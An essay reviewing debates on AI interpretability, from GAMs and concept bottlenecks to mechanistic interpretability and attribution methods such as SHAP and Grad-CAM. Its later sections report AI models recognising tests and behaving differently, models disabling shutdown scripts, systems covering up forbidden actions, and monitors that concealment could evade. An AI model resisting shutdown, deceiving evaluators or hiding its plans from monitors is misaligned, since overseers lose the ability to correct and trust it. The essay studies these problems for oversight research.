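*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretable models, mainly modern GAMs, with black boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls the results strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but larger comparisons are less favourable to interpretable models.

TabArena is a public benchmark for data in tables. Its main readable entry is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees. In *TabArena* (2025), the best version of EBM had an Elo rating of 1,292. LightGBM, a popular method that combines many trees without keeping the features separate, had 1,532. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 points in Elo, the rating system used in chess, means the higher-rated method should win 91% of the time. By the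 same formula, LightGBM should beat EBM about 80% of the time.

Since then the best methods have moved much further ahead. The leaders are now tabular foundation models, networks that developers train in advance and then apply to new tables. The November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) covers 99 methods and 51 datasets. The best method, Kumo-Tabular, has a rating of 1,957, compared with 1,411 for LightGBM and 1,254 for EBM.

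A method can win by a tiny margin, so the size of the errors matters more than the number of wins. On average, the lowest error that any method achieved on a dataset was 20.6% below EBM's, 17.1% below LightGBM's and 4.4% below Kumo-Tabular's. If the lowest error is 10, EBM's is roughly 12.6, LightGBM's 12.1 and Kumo-Tabular's 10.5. A readable model like EBM therefore has only slightly more error than boosted trees, the kind of black box Rudin had in mind for tables, but about a fifth more than the best models of late 2026. Her claim was reasonable when she made it, but it no longer holds for tables in general.

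Rudin replies that benchmarks cannot test one benefit of readable models, because benchmarks keep the data fixed. People who can read a model use it to find mistakes in the data and then build a better model. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1% on fixed data, but reading the models and correcting the data improved results significantly. The pneumonia case is another reason for caution about benchmarks, because the asthma pattern would have raised a model's accuracy score.

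It may also be possible to make part of a foundation model readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model whose final step is a weighted average of known cases. It performs about as well as competing models on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards a score, but not why, because the network that sets the weights is still unreadable.

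### Images and language

A curve for each pixel of a photograph would be useless because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin accepts this and says that interpretability has no clear definition for images. She suggests networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, such a network finds a head, a throat and feathers that resemble stored examples, then adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. The addition is easy to follow, but the similarities are computed by ordinary network layers that nobody can read.

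*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach to text. The developers fix a list of concepts before training and build the model so that its output always breaks down into contributions from those concepts. This answers the objection that no such models exist for language, but only under a looser definition of "interpretable". Lipton's test was whether a person could work through every calculation, and nobody could do that for either kind of network.

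### Concepts that carry hidden information

The best-studied compromise is the concept bottleneck model. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines it as a network whose output depends on the input only through a set of predicted concepts. For example, one part of the network might score a chest scan for "enlarged heart" and "fluid on the lung", and a second part would make a diagnosis from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

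A score can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, the network might give "enlarged heart" a score of 0.91 when the scan came from a portable machine and 0.93 when it did not. A doctor would read both as "yes", but if hospitals mostly use portable machines for very ill patients, the second part of the model can use the difference to improve its diagnosis.

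*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 87%, the leakage is 7 percentage points. Leakage can make human corrections harmful. A doctor who changes a concept score from 0.91 to "yes" erases the extra information hidden in the score, and the diagnosis may get worse even though the correction was right.

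*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, so checking their accuracy is not enough. A low leakage score is not enough either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs, and an overseer who trusted the score would have picked ECBM, the design whose concepts had the least to do with its answers. ECBM scored near zero because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts, so there was nothing to leak.

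Designers can force each score to be a plain yes or no, as in some models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). This limits the extra information a score can carry, but it can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage and describes designs that deliberately give the second part direct access to the image. That may be sensible if accuracy is the aim, but it makes the model much less useful for oversight, because the doctor sees an incomplete list of reasons.

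### Models that are readable only in name

Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, and nobody would study that many graphs. They suggested sorting the terms for each patient by how much each one raises the risk, and said that usually fewer than 100 matter.

Their own example shows the limits of this. One patient had a predicted risk of 92.6%, and the six largest terms, all for drugs the patient had received, suggested a cancer that was not responding to treatment. Together those terms add 1.54 to the log-odds, but going from the average risk of 8.9% to 92.6% takes about 4.9, so they account for less than a third of the rise. Sorting the terms by their contribution to each patient's risk is also a poor way to find a fault like the asthma term, which could rank low for every patient.

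Even a single curve can be hard to read. Koike argues that EBM's curves and grids are often so jagged that practitioners cannot compare them with what they know, and proposes a model made of 15 smooth hills and valleys. In predicting bicycle rentals, its typical error was 66, lower than the 100 for single curves but higher than the 49 for EBM with pairs of features. Using fewer features also simplifies a model, but Chang and colleagues found that GAMs that do this can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

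Some evidence suggests that people understand generalized additive models (GAMs) of moderate size. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites one study in which doctors could interpret a GAM, and another in which users answered questions more accurately with a GAM than with post hoc feature scores. However, understanding a model doesn't guarantee that people will catch its mistakes, and in one experiment a transparent model made people worse at noticing them.

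### What Rudin would require by law

Rudin proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggested a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

The strong rule would forbid less now than when she proposed it, because a seller with a foundation model could often show that no readable model does as well. The weaker rule has held up better, because a hospital that knows the readable model makes a fifth more error can still decide whether the extra error is worth accepting to be able to find other flaws like the asthma term.

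For either rule to work, someone would have to search seriously for the best readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually did best at predicting a quantity. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, the task in most decisions about loans or bail, and a dataset's characteristics gave little indication of which would be. But a seller could comply with the weaker rule by trying one weak method and reporting its score.

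## The view that testing matters more than explanation

People who put testing first think that understanding how a model reaches its decisions is rarely worth extra errors. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a less accurate diagnostic tool leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for needless tests. He wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for this harm.

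### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

London's argument rests on the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible theories, however, have harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. These people developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

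These cases show that a convincing account of why a treatment should work is poor evidence that it does. They are less relevant to whether anyone should know what information a model uses. A doctor who learns that a model relies on the make of the scanner has good reason to retest the model before the hospital buys new scanners, even though this discovery doesn't explain the disease.

London also drew a different lesson from the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. He thought the model was right about who dies under the usual care, which its data could show. It would be a mistake to use it to predict who would be safe at home. He therefore argued that regulators should approve a model for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions.

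That rule would have protected the asthmatics until someone proposed testing the model for the second task. A trial that followed the model's advice would then have had to send some of them home. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial starts. The doctors who read the pneumonia graphs could do this without putting any patient at risk.

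The philosopher Maya Krishnan made a more general case in *Against Interpretability* (2020). According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), she argued that people want interpretability for the sake of other things, such as fairness, and that there may be other ways to get them. For example, a bank can count refusals to find out whether its model refuses more women than men. She also distinguished the causes of an output from its justification. Tracing a signal through a network is like answering "Why do you think so?" with a description of your neurons. She did not claim to have shown that people should give up the concept of interpretability altogether.

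Krishnan's argument is strongest for goals someone has thought of in advance. A bank can count refusals by sex because it knows sex discrimination is possible. Nobody working on the pneumonia data was looking for normal heart rates recorded as zero until they saw an oddly shaped curve.

### False reassurance in health care

Critics in medicine added that explanations can do harm. Writing in *Science* in 2021, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that post hoc explanations give people a false impression of understanding a model, which they called "ersatz understanding". They warned that changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation. They also doubted that explanations help trace mistakes, because a medical system may combine several unreadable components and an investigator would have to piece together an approximate explanation of each.

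Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* gives an example from IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. For a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a drug that doctors use only when cancer has spread there. It cited a study that showed the drug was effective, but not that it suited this patient. The error was obvious, though a subtler one with an equally respectable citation might have gone unnoticed.

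In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that existing explanation methods were unlikely to produce trust or transparency, or to reduce bias, in decisions about individual patients. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three researchers accepted that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour. But they objected that a doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense and has to fall back on intuition.

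Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor does not know whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But each item in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who is told that glucose and body mass index drove a prediction can judge whether that is sensible. This is a fair reply, but it only helps if those two items did drive the prediction.

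### Are machines held to a double standard?

People also give reasons for their choices that do not match what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

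Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, concluded that critics of AI often overestimate how transparent people are. They cite a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed applicant than for an unshaven one. Yet a committee of the British House of Lords had just called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Nobody asks a judge to describe her brain activity when she explains a ruling. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think a machine's explanation should resemble a person's, giving a few main reasons without describing the machine's internal workings.

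The postcode bank could meet this standard by saying "We refused you because of your income", which is the kind of reason a loan officer would give, but is false. When people suspect an employer of discrimination, they don't simply accept the employer's reasons. Researchers send out pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and compare the replies. This test is much easier to run on a model, which can process a thousand versions of one file, each with a single change, and has no memory of earlier versions unless someone gives it one. So the comparison with people supports testing models more than it supports accepting human-style reasons from them.

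Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* defends holding machines to a higher standard than people. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so their failures are fairly predictable. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may discriminate in new ways. This is a good reason to be more careful with machines, but a regulator could respond by asking for more tests rather than explanations. However, auditors usually test for the kinds of discrimination they already know about, so they may miss new ones.

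### *Beyond Explainable AI*

Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, give the fullest recent statement of the view in a 2026 position paper. They object to post hoc explanations that aim to make users trust complex models, but not to interpretable models or to developers examining a network to debug it.

People who hold this view argue that an explanation detailed enough to be faithful is too complicated for most users, while one that users can follow leaves out too much. They also complain that explanations describe the model, but people take them to describe the world. A loan model may give weight to age only to correct some other feature, but an applicant who sees that weight may conclude that age affects whether people repay. They also point out that a heatmap of a mammogram may only highlight the lesion the radiologist has already found, which doesn't help her decide whether to order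 a biopsy.

Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that using a simpler model, M₂, to explain the original model, M₁, is paradoxical. If M₂ matches M₁ completely, M₁ was already readable and M₂ is unnecessary. If M₂ does not match, explaining how the two are related requires a third model, M₃, then a fourth, and so on without end.

Neither half of this argument works. A readable M₂ that matched M₁ completely would be a success because, as Rudin noted, people could use it instead of M₁. A partial explanation needs only a check on whether it is true, such as rerunning the bank's model with a northern address, rather than another explanation.

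Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing explanations with expert checking, which includes standard tests for each field, review panels, certificates that record performance under controlled conditions, audit trails, and networks of experts who can challenge outputs. The public would rely on certified systems as patients rely on a pharmacist, without understanding the chemistry. Afroogh and colleagues admit that expert checking could cause bottlenecks and give professional gatekeepers too much power.

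The proposal does not clearly separate certifying a system once from checking every output. It is practical for experts to certify a system once, but this doesn't show which of its later outputs are wrong. Checking every output catches individual errors but takes up much of the time the system was meant to save. It may also be years before the true outcome is known and experts can tell whether an output was right.

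### What would replace explanations

The most direct test is a clinical trial in which some doctors use the tool, others work without it, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to require more such trials, at least for riskier devices. When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most medical AI devices through a route in which manufacturers show that a device is equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a trial.

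Trials can also test explanations. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing people who see an AI's predictions with explanations to people who see the same predictions without them. Afroogh and colleagues cite one such experiment with 457 clinicians, in which explanations did not help participants recognise a biased model.

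A good average can hide a serious fault, so testers also need results for separate groups. Suppose a tool finds 950 of 1,000 cancers. It might find 873 of the 900 in one ethnic group (97%) but only 77 of the 100 in another (77%). A table of results by group is better evidence of this kind of fault than explanations of single scans, provided that the hospital has recorded each patient's group.

Calibrated uncertainty can help an overseer catch some errors in individual cases without seeing the model's reasons. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the decisions it marks as 70% certain turn out to be right. The loan officer who was right 80% of the time had no reason to overrule a model that was right 90% of the time. But suppose the model marks a tenth of its decisions as doubtful, and is right on only 60% of those and about 93% of the rest. If the officer is still right on 80%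 of the doubtful files, she should decide those herself, which raises overall accuracy from 90% to 92%.

The institution has to keep measuring after deployment. For systems in which language models choose their own tools and sequence of steps, Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant logs and rules that the software enforces while the system runs. Monitoring is also the best basis for deciding whether to switch a system off.

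But monitoring works only if the institution later learns whether the model's decisions were right. A bank finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. When the postcode model turns away well-paid southerners, the bank therefore has no record of the mistake. To find the error, it would have to approve a random sample of the applicants its model rejects and see whether they repay.

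### Contesting a decision and assigning responsibility

An applicant who contests a refusal wants to know whether the model was wrong about her, and learning that it is 90% accurate does little to answer that. Zerilli and colleagues concede that nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis. This objection to the testing view is correct, but a test can supply part of what the applicant needs. Babic and colleagues suggest letting people ask what the model would output with different inputs, which is close to what the EU's Court of Justice proposed for credit scores.

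It is hard for the applicant to know which inputs to change. A model with 50 input features allows 50 changes to a single feature and 1,225 to a pair, even if each feature has only one alternative value. With a faithful explanation, the applicant would know which changes to try first, and could then rerun the model to check the explanation.

Babic and colleagues make an exception to their view for decisions about who gets a scarce resource. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires the hospital to set out the rules in advance. For a system that detects irregular heartbeats, they think accuracy matters more. The same reasoning seems to favour interpretable models for loans, bail and welfare benefits, where people are also owed a rule they can dispute.

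Another reply is that people can be questioned and held responsible. The stocking experiment weakens the first point, since questioning people does not reliably reveal why they acted as they did. But giving a reason also commits a person to it. An officer who says she refused an applicant because of debt will have to justify approving the next applicant with the same debt, and her employer can discipline her if she cannot. A model cannot be disciplined, so responsibility has to fall on the people who built, approved and used it.

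Test records are often more useful than explanations for assigning that responsibility. If a hospital used a tool on children when the maker had tested it only on adults, an inquiry can blame the hospital without knowing why the tool failed. If the hospital used it as intended and the error rate stayed within the published range, perhaps nobody was at fault, as with a known side effect of a drug.

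### Failures outside the test

Tests are least reliable at finding rare failures. A model that fails once in every 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 test cases without failing. If only 30 of those cases come from a small group of patients, a fault that affects one in ten patients in that group has about a 4% chance of being missed. Collecting more cases solves this for common conditions, but for rare ones there may not be enough patients. If a model can recognise that it is being tested, testers also cannot assume that it will behave the same way afterwards.

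Many medical models have not had even the easier tests. The review *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* found that several studies tested their models only on internal data or past records from a single organisation, and few used data from many institutions.

Conditions also change after a test, and in this respect models differ from drugs. A pill has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on local scanners, record-keeping and routines. Afroogh and colleagues mention models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow instead of the disease itself. They use the case to show that explanations made doctors rely on the models too much, but it also suggests that a model might do well in a trial and then fail when the hospital changes its routine. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats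 opacity as a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model will work in new settings.

Monitoring would eventually reveal the change, but perhaps not quickly. Suppose a hospital sees 200 cancers a year and new scanners raise the share that its tool misses from 5% to 10%. The expected number of misses rises from about 0.8 to 1.7 a month, an increase that would be hard to distinguish from chance for many months, and doctors may not discover a missed cancer until much later. Someone who knew that the model depended on the old scanners could have retested it before the switch.

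Performance tests help least with fixing a tool. The table of cancers by ethnic group shows that the tool misses 23 of 100 in one group, but not whether the cause is too few training images, a different type of scanner or mislabelled data. An engineer can narrow down the possibilities by changing one thing at a time and retesting, but has to guess what to change first.

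## The view that oversight requires looking inside the network

Some faults don't show up in test results. Suppose a company trains two AI assistants, and both refuse to help with fraud in all of 1,000 tests. One refuses whenever it recognises fraud, while the other refuses only when the request looks like a test. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish them, because both will keep passing. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one explanation. People who hold this view conclude that an overseer has to examine the mechanism inside the network, because that is where the two assistants differ.

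The argument for looking inside the network does not apply to every model. The bank's model that uses postcodes cannot tell a test from a real application, so an investigator who changes the address on a file will expose its use of postcodes. Behaviour is poor evidence for telling two models apart when nobody can construct an input on which they would differ, which is most likely when a model can recognise a test.

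### From circuits to a deadline

The study of a network's internal computation is called mechanistic interpretability. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, which traced how the units of an image-recognition network combine into larger structures called circuits. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes one such circuit in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A unit that detects cars combines signals from wheel-detecting units below it with other visual signals. People had tried to explain particular decisions of neural networks for decades, but Amodei says that Olah was unusual in trying to understand everything a network does.

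Language models were harder to interpret because most of their units responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Olah and his colleagues attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by mixing several into each. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described solving this problem as the foundation for the rest of the programme. By 2025 Anthropic had extracted more than 30 million concepts from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so those extracted may have been 3% or less of the total.

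Amodei argued for looking inside the network largely because a model might deceive people. If a model is inclined to deceive, its answers are poor evidence of whether it does. He compared questioning such a model to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is "very obviously unreliable". He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan that would be very likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards.

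Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, the date in the headline of Gülen's (2025) news report, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. In his essay, Amodei also gave a more cautious forecast, saying he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years. He worried that this would be too late because he thought extremely capable AI systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

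A scan works as a check only if nobody trains the model to pass it. Amodei therefore advised developers to be very hesitant to train production models on the output of interpretability tools, and not to consult the tools too often while adjusting the training. He also thought it was too early to mandate scans, because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test their models.

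### Google DeepMind changes course

Researchers who think oversight requires looking inside the network disagree about how much they need to see. Some pursue an ambitious programme, seeking a complete account of how a network works, which could in principle rule out a fault. Others take a pragmatic approach and seek only readings that help with a particular safety task, such as detecting whether a model has noticed that it is being tested.

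Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from the ambitious programme to the pragmatic one during 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said that progress towards a complete account had disappointed them. Existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, large models reasoning at length and acting in complicated settings.

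The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that split another network's activations into separate concepts. It judged them by how closely they could reconstruct the original activations from those concepts. The error fell, but nobody knew how much that mattered. The researchers learned more when they tried to use the concepts. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable concepts would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said that the method was good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simpler ones when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect.

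An example from Anthropic impressed them more. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned (unintended) behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model could have been well behaved, or it could have recognised that it was being tested, which Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at doing. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on one prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested real use. When they subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

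The 8% also has more than one possible explanation. The subtraction might have disturbed some concept related to misbehaviour, causing the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened but say researchers need to check for it. They were struck by how little anyone had to understand about Sonnet for the method to work.

Some questions about a model's behaviour can be answered without looking inside the network. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of maths problems after being told that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added that shutdown had absolute priority, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's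 Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain every case. But rewording the prompt had settled the question for Gemini, and the researchers stopped believing that methods that use a model's internals are inherently more rigorous.

### What a clean scan is worth

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but in 2025 he argued against this view. He said that people learn little from failing to find misalignment inside a model, although finding it would be informative.

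For example, suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and has a tool that detects 30% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the tool flags the model, that chance rises to 77%, but if it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7%.

If a tool detected 99% of deceptive models, a clean result would cut the chance that the model is deceptive to about 0.1%. Nanda objects that nobody can show that a tool is that good. Today's tools miss things, and there is no known correct account of a large model to check their results against. It is also unclear whether an overseer would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. Networks seem to contain some clean structure along with many messy special cases. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he cannot be sure.

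He still wanted people to use such readings alongside other safeguards. If a reviewer of the model's written reasoning misses 30% of harmful actions and a monitor of its activations misses 60%, the two together miss only 18%, provided their misses are independent. If the model had learned to conceal its plans from both, they would miss far more.

### Anthropic follows a year later

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic has incidents to investigate in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Those investigations often depend on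 what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

The two companies reached similar positions for partly opposite reasons. DeepMind's team had widened its methods partly because reading a model's written reasoning worked so well. Lindsey worries that written reasoning is becoming less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes inspecting their activations more urgent. Anthropic therefore depends more on interpretability, even though it has lowered its ambitions for it.

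According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Amodei's goal is therefore still unmet, and the time left to reach it is either a few weeks or about a year, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

### The case for a complete account

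The ambitious programme still has defenders. The field survey *Reverse engineering* estimates that it has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking only for himself.

Gao thinks partial tools may fail when people most need them. If developers don't know why a fix works, they can't tell when it will stop working, and future models will probably be very different from today's. He compares this to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears. Someone who understood the mechanism would have a better idea of which changes might break the fix.

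A commenter on Gao's post added that using a partial tool can make it less useful. If a developer discards every model the tool flags and trains new ones until one passes, any deceptive model that passes the 30% tool is one it cannot detect. The commenter thought complete understanding might be less vulnerable to this problem, because developers could find and fix the cause of a fault.

Another commenter doubted that the goal was attainable, arguing that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires knowing the whole network, since any part of it could invalidate the answer. Defenders could settle for well-supported but uncertain answers, but the commenter saw little reason to call that programme ambitious, since its aim would be much the same as that of the pragmatic one.

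Gao answers the complaint about slow progress with measurements. Researchers can switch off everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still behaves the same way. In 2022 the best-known circuit for one simple language task involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team has since explained behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons (the network's units), but only in networks it had trained to have few connections, which are not the kind that companies deploy. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He takes this as a reason to work on better techniques, but it also means that no overseer can have a complete account of a deployed model today.

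Work on very small networks shows how far researchers are from fully understanding large ones. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers. The largest one that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32, while leading language models have many billions. ARC still wants more work on full understanding, and *AlgZoo* suggests that networks with a few hundred adjustable numbers will probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand the large ones.

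Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks the task may be easier than it looked. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. He retrained the old image network with a more modern design and found that nearly all the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been before. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

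Other researchers were sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of ARC said researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings.

Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, an overseer would have to follow many of them at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active for each word or word fragment to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many.

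### What each programme would have to show an overseer

A complete account would have to justify a negative claim, such as that a model has no mechanism for behaving differently under test. One of Gao's proposed checks is to replace a model's activations with the values that the explanation predicts and see whether the model performs as well as before. Matching the model's average performance would not be enough, because a rule that affects one request in a million barely changes the average but could be the rule the overseer is looking for. The researchers would therefore have to show what the unexplained part of the network could do, and that their method does not produce equally convincing accounts of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods can produce such accounts.

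Researchers in the pragmatic programme have to show how often their readings of a network are right and whether these readings work better than simpler methods. They can measure this by training a hidden goal into a model and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Nanda and colleagues approve of such exercises but note that in one of them, the investigators had access to training data that included the suspicious documents used to plant the goal, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. If a model had developed the goal by itself, there would be no planted documents to find.

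The overseer also needs to know how often a monitor raises false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose it catches 30% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 of a million conversations are deceptive, it will flag about 10,000, of which 30 are deceptive. Someone would have to read more than 300 flagged conversations, on average, to find each deceptive one, and the monitor would miss the other 70.

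## Whether heatmaps and feature scores show what the model computed

An overseer who cannot read a network's activations can still ask which parts of the input affected the output. An attribution method gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. Scores drawn over an image form a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Heatmaps are among the most widely used post hoc explanations.

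### How the scores are calculated

The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. If S is the model's output, the score for input feature xᵢ is:

gradientᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A unit in the loan network with weights of 2 for income and −1 for debt has gradients of 2 and −1 whenever its total is positive. Some methods multiply each gradient by its input, which gives 1.2 for an income of 0.6 and −0.5 for a debt of 0.5. But if income falls to 0.2, the total is −0.1 and the unit outputs zero. A slight change in either input leaves the output at zero, so both gradients are zero, even though raising income above 0.25 would change the output.

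Integrated Gradients tries to avoid this problem. It starts from a baseline input b, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input and averages the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

Two other variants are meant to produce clearer heatmaps. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network.

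Grad-CAM uses a late layer of an image network instead of the pixels. The layer produces a stack of coarse grids, and each grid Aₖ records where one pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to find how much that pattern raises the score for a class, then adds the grids using those averages as weights:

wₖ = average over the cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

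Suppose a grid for pointed ears has a weight of 0.8 and a grid for grass has a weight of −0.2. A cell with 0.5 in the first grid and 1 in the second gets a heatmap value of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The grids are often only 7 cells wide, so the heatmap cannot separate objects that lie close together.

LIME needs only the model's outputs. It divides an image into patches, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and runs the model on each copy. It then looks for a simple linear formula g that comes close to the model's outputs f, by minimising:

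Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the copies z, and the weight π(z) is smaller for copies that differ more from the original. The coefficients of the linear formula become the scores. For a loan application, LIME changes items such as income instead of hiding patches.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a 1950s method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine starting from a baseline applicant and filling in the real applicant's details one at a time, in random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when its real value goes in, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. For n features:

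φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

The sum covers every set T of the other features, and v(T) is the model's output when only the features in T have their real values. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP usually estimates the sum from a sample of them.

### One known model with several sets of scores

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has savings or a guarantor. The model outputs 1 if either is present and 0 if neither is, and this applicant has both. With a baseline applicant who has neither, savings get a credit of 1 if they go in first and 0 if they go in second:

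φ = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

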